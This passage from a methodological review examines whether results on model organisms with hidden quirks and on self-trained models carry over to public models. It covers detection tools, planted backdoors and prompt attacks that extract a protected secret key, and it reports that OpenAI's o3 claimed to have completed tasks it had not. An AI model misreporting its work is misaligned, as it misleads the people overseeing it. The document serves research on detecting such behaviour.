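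The researchers used seven training methods. For six, they trained a finished model on example conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without unrelated data. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one over the other. For the seventh, they repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk built into the data. They consider this integrated method more realistic because the quirk arises during broad training.

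They also made 96 distilled variants by training a clean model on the responses of an organism, or of a model instructed to show the quirk. They then tried four techniques for detecting the quirks:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- Steering uses the difference δ, as described above.
- The logit lens translates activations from the middle of a model into words, as though they came from its final layer.
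- The Jacobian lens is a logit lens that corrects for changes between layers.

Activation oracles identified the quirks at very different rates, although the researchers had matched the organisms on how often they showed them:

| Type of organism | Average success |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Distilled from conversation-trained organisms | 28.9% |
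| Distilled from document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Distilled from DPO organisms | 5.6% |

In every group, both oracles and steering had their lowest or nearly their lowest success on models trained with integrated DPO. The order of the other training methods varied with the quirk, the detection technique and the base model. Szablewski and colleagues also rebuilt the submarine organisms from newly generated data, using the same methods and keeping the quirk at a similar frequency, and the new versions were generally harder to detect. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this only for the cake quirk.

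Mixing in unrelated data was less effective than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with OLMo organisms, the oracle's success fell substantially in two, rose in two and changed little in four. Researchers therefore can't assume that adding unrelated data makes an organism a harder test.

The study's main limits are that its models are small and their quirks are harmless. Integrated DPO also changes only one stage of training. Still, the results show that researchers cannot assume a behaviour is equally hard to detect in a model organism and a public model just because both show it equally often.

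### Damage from training

Wang, Bau and Wallace (October 2026) raised a different problem in *How to Train Your Model Organism*: the training can damage a model in other ways. They first examined Pando, a published set of organisms that follow a hidden rule when answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a particular car. They retrained 80 of these organisms from the original model with DPO, keeping each one's rule the same.

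The published versions scored 85.7% as high as the original model on chat quality. They scored 46.7% on natural reasoning, where 100% means that a judge can't tell an organism's reasoning from the original model's. By the paper's formula, the judge could tell them apart about 77% of the time. Some organisms gave no explanation when asked for one, because their training had rewarded only a single word. Retraining recovered much of what the organisms had lost.

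Wang, Bau and Wallace then tested whether the damage affected detection. The logit lens tended to become more useful for working out the rule in organisms whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most with retraining. Changes in the quality scores explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much more useful the lens became. They tested nine tools, but the result was significant enough that it is unlikely to be a fluke of testing several.

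They found a similar pattern in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in organisms with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), better chat quality (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58). The closer an organism was to the original model, the easier it was to read the quirk from its activations. With only 19 organisms, these correlations are imprecise, and the true correlation with natural reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.8. The organisms also have three different quirks, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between quirks.

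Other researchers have noticed such damage. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* called for much more natural model organisms. Wang, Bau and Wallace cite it for the finding that many published model organisms have become worse at following instructions.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained their own organisms to give biased answers to medical questions, and audited 163 of them. The relationship between an organism's performance and the number of bias-related words the Jacobian lens revealed depended on the type of bias. Among organisms biased by a patient's race, the lens revealed more of these words in those with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among those biased by gender, it revealed fewer in those with better chat quality (−0.40).

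Adding chat data made these organisms' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because they picked up the style of the added text. The organisms trained without chat data also had almost no traces to remove, possibly because they had been trained only to choose an answer, not on thousands of documents about one subject. Averaging an organism's weights with those of the original model worked better. One organism, given 80% of the weight in the average, showed its bias as often as before and lost less of its medical accuracy.

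### Why training can make detection easier or harder

*The Model Organism Lottery* suggests that common training methods make hidden behaviour too easy to detect, while *How to Train Your Model Organism* suggests that they can make it too hard. Both can be true, because training can both leave traces and cause damage, and detection techniques may respond differently to each.

Steering amplifies whatever fine-tuning changed, so it works better when the traces are strong. The logit lens needs activations that still translate into sensible words, so damage to the model may affect it more. In both studies, DPO is the method that separates trace strength from damage. DPO organisms generally kept more of the original model's abilities than those trained directly on conversations or documents. If DPO also leaves weaker traces, using it instead of the usual methods would make quirks harder to find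 by steering but could make them easier to read with the logit lens.

The evidence only partly fits this explanation. Integrated DPO was hard for oracles and steering, though the logit lens was an exception for the Italian food quirk. But the organisms distilled from DPO organisms were hard for all the techniques. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distillation removes the unnatural style of the original training data. Distillation could also have damaged the models. The researchers checked that the distilled organisms wrote coherently but didn't measure their general knowledge or chat quality, so a low detection rate doesn't show that an organism is realistic.

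Researchers could test the explanation by varying traces and damage separately. For example, they could make several versions of an organism that show the quirk equally often and have equally strong traces but differ in chat quality, then run all four techniques on each.

Until then, nobody will know whether detection rates on model organisms are higher or lower than they would be on public models. If traces and damage push a score in opposite directions by unknown amounts, it can't serve as an upper or lower limit. The problem is less severe for membership inference on image classifiers, where heavy overfitting at least suggests the direction of the error.

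### The missing comparison with public models

The most direct test would compare detection rates on organisms with those on public models that acquired similar behaviours during ordinary training, but researchers have no agreed set of such models. Developers don't label hidden behaviours and would often try to remove any they knew about. Some known cases of dishonesty come from closed models, such as OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks that it hadn't. Outside researchers can't examine a closed model's activations, so they can't use any of the four techniques on it.

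If researchers use activation oracles to search public models for hidden behaviours, and then test activation oracles on the models they find, the technique will look better than it is, because the collection will leave out the behaviours it missed. Researchers need an independent way to establish what each model does, and evidence that models without a known behaviour lack it. Otherwise, they can't tell a false alarm from a discovery, as with the presumed-clean image classifiers in the previous section.

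The closest existing substitute is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026), which studies public models from Chinese developers, mainly two Qwen3 models. These models often refuse to answer questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model and checked with another.

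Several methods produced more truthful answers, and one of the best was having the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. The strongest methods also worked on larger public models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false answers. Plain-text continuation was also the agent's best tool in *AuditBench* when a second model generated a variety of texts to continue. This is some evidence that the method transfers from organisms to public models, although the two studies measured different outcomes. The *AuditBench* agent had to identify an unknown behaviour, while Casademunt and colleagues knew what the models were concealing and measured how many facts they revealed.

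Censorship is also only one kind of behaviour, and results for it may not hold for a model that cheats on programming tests. The questions are not a random sample, because Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 and kept the 100 that one Qwen3 model answered least accurately, using ten of those to tune the methods. They considered adding a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but left it out because it gave false answers much less often. They suggest this may be because the underlying Llama model was uncensored. If so, a public model's behaviour can depend on both the model it started from and the model whose answers it learned from, and a useful collection of models would have to record both.

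## Correcting a result for known differences between models

Researchers who know how their self-trained models differ from public checkpoints can sometimes correct an attack score for those differences. Survey researchers have long made such corrections. In AI evaluation, *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) corrects for unrepresentative human raters. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is closer to attack research because it predicts an attack's success rate on one language model from results on similarly behaving models. Correcting scores from self-trained models to match the mix of public checkpoints is still a proposal, as are the other applications to models below.

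### Reweighting twenty models

The correction takes five steps:

1. List the properties that probably change the attack's success, ideally before seeing the results.
2. Measure these properties in the tested models and in the population.
3. Check that every kind of model in the population also occurs in the sample.
4. Weight each tested model by its kind's share of the population divided by its kind's share of the sample.
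5. Report how much precision the weighting cost.

For membership inference, the list might include the degree of overfitting, the number of classes, the number of training images per class and whether the model was pretrained. A long list makes the third step harder, because even five yes-or-no properties define 32 kinds of model, so a sample of 20 models can't include them all.

Suppose researchers list only overfitting and test 20 models in the same invented proportions as before, 4 that overfit lightly and 16 that overfit heavily. Among public checkpoints, 90% overfit lightly.

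| Overfitting | Models | Average AUC | Weight per model | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 18 |
| High | 16 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 2 |

The unweighted average is 0.75. The weighted average is (18 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.80) / 20 = 0.575, which matches the population.

The second step can go wrong even if the researchers test the right models. *Weight a Minute* (2025) used simulations based on diabetes data to show that weighting to an unrepresentative population gives an estimate for that population instead of the intended one. Suppose the 90% figure came from well-documented checkpoints, and the true share among all public checkpoints was 70%. The correct average would be 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.625, so the weighted estimate of 0.575 would be too low.

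### The loss of precision

The weighted estimate depends mostly on four models, so it is less precise than an ordinary average of 20. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which *Nonparametric Estimation of Population Average Dose-Response Curves using Entropy Balancing Weights* (2020) credits to Kish (1965):

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 20² / (4 × 4.5² + 16 × 0.125²) ≈ 4.9.

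*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting surveys, explains that this is roughly the number of independent observations that would give the same precision without weights. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.05 among models of the same kind, the standard error rises from 0.05 / √20 ≈ 0.011 to 0.05 / √4.9 ≈ 0.023.

Testing more models of the wrong kind hardly helps. Adding 80 heavily overfitted models would leave the effective sample size at about 4.9, while adding 16 lightly overfitted ones would raise it to about 24.

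*Leveraging Population Outcomes to Improve the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2021) examines whether weighting is worth this loss when the sample and the population differ a lot. In the example it clearly is, because the unweighted average is off by 0.175, almost eight times the weighted estimate's standard error. But if the AUC differed by only 0.01 between the two kinds, the unweighted average would be off by 0.007 and its typical total error would be about 0.013, compared with 0.023 for the weighted estimate. The unweighted average would then be the better choice. Researchers don't know the true difference in advance, so they should report both estimates.

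Researchers can regain some precision if they can predict the outcome for the whole population. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) describes an estimator that combines prediction with weighting. Researchers could run a low-compute membership inference attack on many public checkpoints and a high-compute one, such as LiRA, only on the 20 self-trained models. They would then use these 20 models to learn to predict the LiRA score from the low-compute attack's score and the overfitting level. The estimate would be the average prediction for the public checkpoints plus the weighted average of the prediction errors on the 20 models.

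Statisticians call this method doubly robust because the estimate is right in large samples if either the predictions or the weights are right. With 20 models, that guarantee is weak. The method also needs public checkpoints with known training data, because without that data nobody can score even the attack that takes little compute.

### Unmeasured differences

Reweighting corrects only for the properties that researchers measured. Suppose that pretraining also matters, but nobody recorded it. Among lightly overfitted models, the AUC is 0.60 for those trained from scratch and 0.50 for pretrained ones. Two of the four in the sample are pretrained, which gives the average of 0.55. Among lightly overfitted public checkpoints, 90% are pretrained, so their average is only 0.51. If heavily overfitted models still average 0.80, the true population average is

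0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.539.

The reweighted estimate of 0.575 is much closer to this than 0.75 is, but it makes the attack's advantage over guessing look nearly twice as large as it is. The effective sample size does not reveal this error, because it depends only on the weights.

Evidence from psychology suggests that such errors are common. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two large replication projects, in which 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites that tested the same hypothesis, they used the result at one to predict the result at the other, adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They checked how often a 95% prediction interval contained the actual result.

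The intervals contained the target less than 95% of the time, with or without the adjustment. Adjusting didn't reliably bring the estimates closer to the target, and it sometimes made the intervals less reliable by understating the remaining uncertainty. All the sites had tried to follow the same procedure, so differences in experimental design can't easily explain the failures.

Jin and colleagues also found a pattern that might help researchers allow for unrecorded differences. Measured in standard deviations, the shift in results that recorded characteristics left unexplained was usually smaller than the shift in those characteristics. The recorded shift therefore gave a rough upper limit on the effect of unrecorded differences.

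In the example, the share of heavily overfitted models falls from 80% to 10%, a drop of 1.75 sample standard deviations. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.05 among models of the same kind, the limit on the unexplained shift is 1.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09. The population average would then lie between about 0.49 and 0.66, before allowing for sampling error.

That range is hard to justify for public checkpoints. Jin and colleagues expect the pattern when sites try to copy one another and differ for many small, accidental reasons, but not when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. Moving from self-trained to public models is more like a change in recruitment. Researchers could test the pattern on public checkpoints with known training data, where they can compare predicted scores with real ones.

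### A sample with no lightly overfitted models

Reweighting can't help if all 20 models overfit heavily. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) gives the same warning for tests of medical prediction models. Software that gives the 20 models equal weights would report an AUC of 0.80 and an effective sample size of 20. This result would look four times as informative as the reweighted one, although it provides no direct evidence about 90% of the population.

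Researchers can still give a range. If the attack is never worse than guessing on average, the AUC on lightly overfitted models is between 0.5 and 1.0, so the population average is between

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53 and 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.98.

If they also assume that overfitting never makes a model safer, the upper limit for the AUC on lightly overfitted models falls from 0.98 to 0.80, and the range narrows to 0.53–0.80. This range is still wide, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 0.80 alone.

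### When several explanations fit the same data

The problem is harder when models differ in several properties at once. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) studies the same problem for experiments run at a few sites, which differ in properties that are the same for everyone at a site, such as local interest rates. If there are more such properties than comparisons between sites, many combinations of effects fit the data equally well. Boyarsky and colleagues keep all the combinations that fit and report the smallest and largest effects they imply for a new site.

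Their simplest example has two sites and two properties. The effect of the treatment at any site is

baseline + a × first property + b × second property.

The first site has neither property, so its effect is the baseline. The second has both, and its effect is 1.2 above the baseline, so a + b = 1.2. The new site has only the first property, so its effect is the baseline plus a. The data fit a = 1.2 and b = 0 but also a = 0 and b = 1.2, or a = 5 and b = −3.8. Without a further assumption, the effect at the new site could have any value.

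If neither property can change the effect by more than 1 in either direction, a and b are each at most 1. They add up to 1.2, so a must be at least 0.2, and the effect at the new site is between 0.2 and 1 above the baseline. A stricter limit gives a narrower range, but a limit below 0.6 would contradict the data because a and b couldn't add up to 1.2.

If effects increase in a straight line, the same two sites determine the effect exactly at a site with twice as much of both properties, even though that site lies outside the observed range. The effect there is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 above the baseline.

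This applies to models if we treat each model as a site and the images used to test the attack as the people at that site. Suppose an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on lightly overfitted, pretrained models and 0.67 on heavily overfitted models trained from scratch. The owner of a public checkpoint that is pretrained but heavily overfitted wants to know the attack's AUC on it. If changing either property alone can shift the AUC by at most 0.10, the checkpoint's AUC is between 0.57 and 0.65. If the researchers assume only that neither overfitting nor training from scratch lowers the AUC, the range is 0.55 to 0.67.

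More queries to the same models make the figures of 0.55 and 0.67 more precise, but they don't narrow these ranges, because they don't separate the effect of overfitting from that of training from scratch. If five self-trained models are all convolutional networks, even a million queries to each can't show how the attack's success would change on a transformer. Five models also provide at most four independent comparisons, which is too few to determine the separate effects of six properties, even if all six vary.

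The method assumes that the effects of the properties add together, which is a strong assumption for models. König and colleagues cite research in which conclusions about the best training data reversed when other training settings changed. Researchers can relax the assumption by adding terms for such interactions, but each term is another unknown to estimate from the same few models.

### Predicting the effect of microcredit

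Boyarsky and colleagues tried their method on seven experiments that gave households in different countries access to small loans (microcredit). They hid one country's results, used the other six to predict how much the loans affected household revenue there, and compared the prediction with the hidden result. The actual effects in Bosnia and Morocco were almost the same, at 79.8 and 80.9 units of revenue.

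The countries differed in interest rate, loan size and how lenders promoted the loans. With squares and combinations of these properties, the model had nine terms. Six countries give only five comparisons, so four combinations of the nine effects remained undetermined. Boyarsky and colleagues added three restrictions, one at a time:

- A change of one standard deviation in any term can change revenue by at most one standard deviation.
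- A higher interest rate doesn't increase the benefit of access to credit, either directly or in combination with another property.
- No squared or combined term has a larger effect than any of the three properties by itself.

After the first two restrictions, the range for Bosnia was still about 4,390 units wide and included zero. The third restriction narrowed it to 37.1 to 127.3, which contains the actual effect. For Morocco, the same three restrictions left a range from −1,653 to 4,763. Morocco's loans differed from those elsewhere mostly in ways that couldn't be learned from the other six countries' data, so its prediction depended much more on extrapolation.

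The Bosnian result is less impressive than its narrow range suggests. With sampling error included, the 95% intervals extended from −1,070 to 1,407. When Boyarsky and colleagues divided the data differently for estimation, four of seven divisions produced no solution that satisfied both the estimates and the restrictions. Removing any one of the six countries widened the range enough to include zero.

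The third restriction is also questionable because it limits the combined effect of promotion and loan size by the effect of the interest rate, which has no obvious connection to either. When Boyarsky and colleagues compared each combination only with the properties in it, the range for Bosnia included zero.

They recommend choosing restrictions before the analysis, adding them one at a time and reporting every step, including cases with no solution. For attacks on models, such bounds are worthwhile if researchers have independent reasons for the restrictions and the range settles the question. For example, an owner who would keep a checkpoint private if the AUC exceeded 0.7 can act on a range of 0.57–0.65, but not on one of 0.53–0.80.

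Researchers who train models can also train the missing kind of model and test it, an option economists often lack. In the two-site example, they could train a heavily overfitted, pretrained model and measure its AUC. Bounds are more useful when the missing kind is too expensive to train, such as a very large language model.

### Transferring only the direction

Some decisions depend only on the direction of an effect, while others depend on its size. Someone choosing between two backdoor detectors mainly needs to know which is better, but the owner of a medical model needs to know how much patient data might leak. Egami and Hartman propose a test for whether the direction of an effect generalises. Researchers deliberately vary the populations, treatments, outcomes or settings, test the direction in each variation and calculate how many effects have the predicted sign.

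Suppose that a new attack has a higher AUC than an older one on each of five models. A one-sided p-value is the probability of a lead at least as large as the observed one if the new attack were really no better. Let the five p-values be 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20. To test whether the new attack is better on at least four models, the researchers combine only the two largest, 0.03 and 0.20. If the new attack were really better on three models or fewer, at least two of the five leads would be due to chance, and those two p-values are the weakest evidence against that. If the p-values are independent and q is their product, the combined p-value is

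q × (1 − ln q) = 0.006 × (1 + 5.1) ≈ 0.037.

If the researchers test all five models on the same images, the p-values may not be independent. A more cautious version of the test allows for any dependence:

| Claim | p-value if independent | p-value with any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least 3 of 5 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Better on at least 4 of 5 | 0.037 | 0.06 |
| Better on all 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

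At the usual 5% threshold, the researchers can claim that the new attack is better on at least four of the models if the p-values are independent, and on at least three otherwise.

Extending this result to public checkpoints requires what Egami and Hartman call the range assumption, which is that the effect in the target population lies between the smallest and largest true effects in the variations. Under this assumption, if all five true leads are positive, the average lead on public checkpoints must be positive. If only four are positive, that is still useful evidence, but the average lead on public checkpoints could be zero or negative, like the fifth.

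The range assumption is weaker than the assumptions behind reweighting, because researchers don't need to know the mix of public checkpoints or measure every effect modifier. But it can fail if the tested models are too similar. In the earlier comparison of invented attacks, the original attack beat the second rival only on heavily overfitted models. If researchers tested five such models, the original attack would win on all of them, even though it does worse than the rival on average across public checkpoints. To make the assumption plausible, researchers should include models on which they expect the new attack to lose or have its smallest lead.

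Egami and Hartman's reanalysis of a door-to-door campaign in Miami shows that a result can lose statistical significance when it is generalised in several ways at once. Canvassers had tried to reduce prejudice against transgender people and increase support for a law against discrimination. To test whether the effect would survive hostile political advertising, Egami and Hartman used measurements taken before respondents saw an attack advertisement, immediately afterwards and some weeks later. The effect was positive and significant in all three measurements. When they also weighted the respondents to represent all registered voters in the county, the three estimates stayed positive, but none was significant at any threshold of the test.

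They note that more variations make the range assumption more credible but usually leave less data for each. This trade-off is milder with models, because researchers can test every model on the same images. The main burden is training the extra models.

### When the signs of different studies agree

Researchers often skip a formal test and count how many published studies found an effect in the same direction. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, prove that such agreement is informative about external validity only under strict conditions. They divide the difference between two results into three parts:

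difference = random error + difference due to setting + difference due to study design.

Slough and Tyson call studies harmonised if they compare the same two conditions and measure the outcome in the same way. The true effects in harmonised studies have the same sign exactly when the direction of the effect is the same in all the settings. Without harmonisation, the signs can differ even if the direction is the same everywhere. Two differences in design can also make the signs agree when the direction varies.

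In model stealing, the direction of an effect can depend on study design. Oliynyk and colleagues compared two surrogates and found that the smaller one did better after 1,000 queries but worse after 45,000. If one study used 1,000 queries on self-trained models and another used 45,000 on public ones, readers might wrongly attribute the reversal to the difference in models.

More studies don't solve this problem. Slough and Tyson show that each additional study with a different design can only add to the cases in which results differ in sign because of design. Extra studies still reduce random error, so a large collection may look convincing even though the differences in design remain.

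They recommend changing one thing at a time. For models, researchers would first run the same two attacks on self-trained and public models, with the same data, number of queries and score. They would then vary the attacks on one fixed set of models to see whether the sign depends on the design. Finally, they would change the models and the attacks together to check whether the design has the same influence on both kinds of model.

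## Choosing public models to test and reporting the limits

Researchers can seldom test an attack on more than a few dozen public checkpoints. They can choose these in at least four ways, each of which suits different claims:

| Way of choosing | Claims it supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a list | The average, or the share of models above a threshold | A small sample may miss rare kinds of model |
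| Random draw within groups | The same, plus an average for each group | Researchers must sort the models before drawing |
| Deliberate spread over effect modifiers | How the effect changes with the modifiers, and whether its direction holds | The plain average means little |
| Most downloaded models | Results for those particular models | No evidence about less popular models |

### Random draws

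Random sampling doesn't require knowing the effect modifiers, but Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, argue that it is usually unsuitable for choosing a small number of cases. In the invented population described earlier, where 10% of public checkpoints overfit heavily, a random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them (0.9^20).

Drawing within groups removes this risk. With the same average AUCs as before (0.55 and 0.80) and a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, the standard errors for 20 models are:

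| Sample | Population average | Average for heavily overfitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random draw | 0.020 | Depends on how many turn up |
| 18 light, 2 heavy | 0.011 | 0.035 |
| 10 light, 10 heavy | 0.014 | 0.016 |

Sampling models in proportion to the population gives a more precise overall average, but sampling equal numbers from each group is better for studying the vulnerable minority. With equal numbers, researchers have to weight the groups 90 to 10 when they calculate the overall average. They also need to know each model's group before sampling, so they may have to group models by dataset or architecture instead of by how much they overfit.

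A random sample can still be biased if some of the chosen units drop out. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) notes that sites often decline to join a trial, and that the estimate is biased if a site's chance of inclusion is correlated with the effect there. Researchers who sample public models lose some too. Falk and colleagues left out models with missing weights or badly saved files, and models that would load only by running the developer's own code. A study of membership inference would also lose every model with unknown training data. If developers who document their data also do more to prevent overfitting, results on the remaining models will understate the attack's average success.

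### Deliberate spread

Researchers who know the main effect modifiers can choose models to cover them. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this for experimental sites. Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling looks for sites whose weighted averages closely match the other sites' characteristics. The paper's own method looks for sites that are each close to some of the others, and predicts the effect at an untested site from its nearest tested neighbour.

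Suppose six public models have overfitting levels of 0, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 points, and researchers can test only two. If they match by weighted averages, they would choose the models at 0 and 30, because a weighted average of these two levels can equal any of the others. For example, a weight of two thirds on 0 and one third on 30 gives 10. With the nearest-neighbour method, they would choose the models at 5 and 25, so that every untested model is within five points of a tested one.

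If the AUC rises in a straight line, the mixtures predict it correctly for all six models. But if the AUC is 0.55 up to 10 points and 0.80 from 20 points, the mixture predicts 0.63 for the model at 10 points, while that model's nearest neighbour gives the correct 0.55. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, relying on the nearest neighbour best protects against the worst case when effects may vary greatly between sites.

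They applied both methods to an experiment in Bangladesh that taught rural households to receive money from relatives in the city by mobile phone. The original researchers had picked one of 41 migration routes, partly because the training seemed likely to work there. For an experiment on one route, both methods yielded a different, more typical route. For an experiment on two routes, the two methods yielded different pairs from each other.

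Results from sites chosen because a treatment is likely to work there can be seriously misleading about other sites. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* examined 111 trials of an American energy-saving programme. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the programme's effect at the next 101, even though they used detailed data. This was partly because energy companies in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more. Security researchers may similarly develop an attack on models where they expect it to succeed.

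Whether a deliberate choice beats a random one depends on how much researchers know. In *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024) used an economic model to predict how effects would vary between sites in South Asia. They found that choosing sites at random, or choosing those with the largest expected effects, was much less efficient than choosing the best ones.

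*Where to Experiment?* (Bouyamourn, 2025) found that optimised selection beats random selection only if the recorded characteristics explain more than about half of the variation in effects, and can do worse if they explain less. Overfitting explained only about 4% of the variation in membership inference AUC among SecurityNet's CIFAR-10 benchmark models, so researchers choosing among such models would probably do better to draw at random than to optimise for overfitting alone.

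### The most downloaded models

Testing the most downloaded models gives direct evidence about models that many people use, but those models make up only part of all downloads. In the all-time ranking by Longpre and colleagues, which counts only downloads in a model's first year, the top ten accounted for about 16% of downloads.

This ranking also needs cleaning. Three of the ten entries are called "misc", "dependencies" and "fav_models", which suggests they are collections of files rather than single models. The others range from language models to image generators, so researchers would have to rank models within one task before running the same attack on all of them.

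Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit an adapted model's downloads to its base model. This makes sense for an attack on the base model's training data, but researchers should count each adapted model separately when the attack targets the fine-tuning data.

### Models from the same family

Whichever method researchers use, they may end up with many relatives of the same model. Cross-cultural researchers face a similar problem, which they call Galton's problem. *Parasites and politics* explains that societies that inherited a custom from a common source are copies of one original, not independent cases.

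Treating such societies as independent can create false patterns. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of a well-known link between how common disease is in a culture and political conservatism, which is no longer significant once researchers allow for shared language families and regions. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for such connections between nations.

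Fine-tuned versions of one base model raise the same problem. If researchers test n models in families of m, and r is the correlation between the results of two models in the same family, the sample carries about as much information on the average as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent models. For 40 models in four families of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 40 / 5.5, or about 7. Testing 100 models from each family would raise the figure only to 7.9, so eight unrelated models would be more informative than all 400.

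How strongly attack results correlate within model families is largely unknown. Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of related models on Hugging Face, such as their licences, languages and tasks. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its offspring. But models with similar metadata, such as the same licence, aren't necessarily equally vulnerable to attack.

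Versions of a single model can differ greatly in how often some attacks succeed. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave language models a secret key, told them to protect it, and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 18% of the time against CodeLlama 7B, a programming model from Meta, and 70% of the time against a version compressed to two bits per weight. With Llama 2 7B, the same compression reduced the success rate from 6.1% to 1.6%. Success rates also differed between four-bit versions of CodeLlama from two sources, at 15% and 58%.

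Researchers can estimate the correlation by testing at least two models from each of several families. They may need separate estimates for different attacks. For example, two fine-tuned versions of a model probably reveal similar information about the base model's training data but may differ in how much they reveal about their own fine-tuning data.

Models can also share flaws without sharing a base model. Tao and colleagues' triggers, described earlier, caused errors in networks trained separately on the same dataset. A language model trained on another model's answers may also share flaws with it. Grouping models only by base model would miss these connections.

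The simplest remedy is to test one model per family, but this can leave very little data. *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* notes that psychologists who grouped countries into regions were left with only 6–10 data points. Anthropologists built a sample of societies to minimise shared history, yet related societies in it still resembled each other. Researchers can instead keep all the models and include family membership in the statistical analysis, but this doesn't add evidence about properties that vary only between families. If two of the four base models are transformers and two are convolutional networks, a comparison of these architectures rests on only four cases, even with 40 models.

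### Predicting the result for the next model

The owner of a public checkpoint wants to know how well an attack would work on that model, but papers usually report an average. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. A prediction interval shows where the result for another model is likely to fall. If the results are roughly normally distributed and the n tested models are unrelated, the intervals are

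confidence interval = average ± t × SD / √n,

prediction interval = average ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n),

where SD is the standard deviation between models and t is a multiplier that approaches 1.96 for a 95% interval as n grows.

Suppose 40 models have an average AUC of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If they belong to four families with a within-family correlation of 0.5, both intervals become wider:

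| 95% interval | 40 unrelated models | Four families of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the average | 0.62–0.68 | 0.53–0.77 |
| Prediction interval for an unrelated new model | 0.45–0.85 | 0.40–0.90 |

With 4,000 unrelated models, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.647–0.653, but the prediction interval would still be 0.45–0.85, because testing more models doesn't make them more alike. With only five models, the prediction interval would be 0.35–0.95, which is almost useless to an owner. If the owner's model belongs to one of the four families, the interval narrows to about 0.15 on either side of that family's average.

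Attack scores may not be normally distributed, particularly if a few models are highly vulnerable, but a simpler rule works for any distribution. If researchers draw n unrelated models at random from the same population as the owner's model, the probability that the owner's model scores between the lowest and highest in the sample is (n − 1) / (n + 1). That is 95% for 39 models and 67% for five.

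Neither method works if researchers measure variation only between images. *The generalizability crisis* makes a similar criticism of psychologists, who commonly allow for variation between people but not between the tasks, materials or research sites they also want to generalise to.

### Pairing self-trained and public models

Public models offer variety, while self-trained models have known training data and backdoors. For some purposes, variety can matter more. Falk and colleagues trained a system to represent and generate neural network weights, and it often worked better when trained on models from Hugging Face than on uniform laboratory collections. But their system didn't require a record of which images each model had been trained on, whereas a membership inference test does.

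Researchers could therefore combine the two kinds of model. For membership inference, they would start with public checkpoints that have a known split between training and test data. They would then train a partner for each, using the same architecture and dataset, and also test targets trained in the way that is usual in attack papers. The attacker would have the same data and resources in every case. Suppose the average AUCs are:

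- 0.75 on the usual targets,
- 0.62 on the matched partners,
- 0.58 on the public checkpoints.

When researchers match the architecture and dataset, most of the 0.17 gap disappears. The remaining 0.04 must come from other differences, such as tuning or training length. If this remainder is consistently small, matched self-trained models are reasonable substitutes for public models of the same kind in experiments that need full knowledge of the training data.

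Pairing also improves precision, because differences between architectures and datasets largely cancel within each pair. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the correlation within pairs is 0.8, the average difference across ten pairs has a standard error of 0.02. Without pairing, researchers would need 50 models of each kind to match this.

To test a backdoor detector on public models, researchers could fine-tune one copy of each checkpoint to plant a backdoor and another copy on clean data, then run the detector on both copies and the original. The clean copy shows whether the detector responds to the backdoor or only to fine-tuning. If the original already had an unknown backdoor, both copies would probably inherit it, so comparing them would still isolate much of the new backdoor's effect. But the results might not hold for backdoors that attackers plant when they first train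 a model.

This design costs more than testing either kind of model alone, and few researchers can afford to train partners for the largest language models. They can still pair smaller models and check whether the gap changes with size, but any trend they find may not hold for much larger models.

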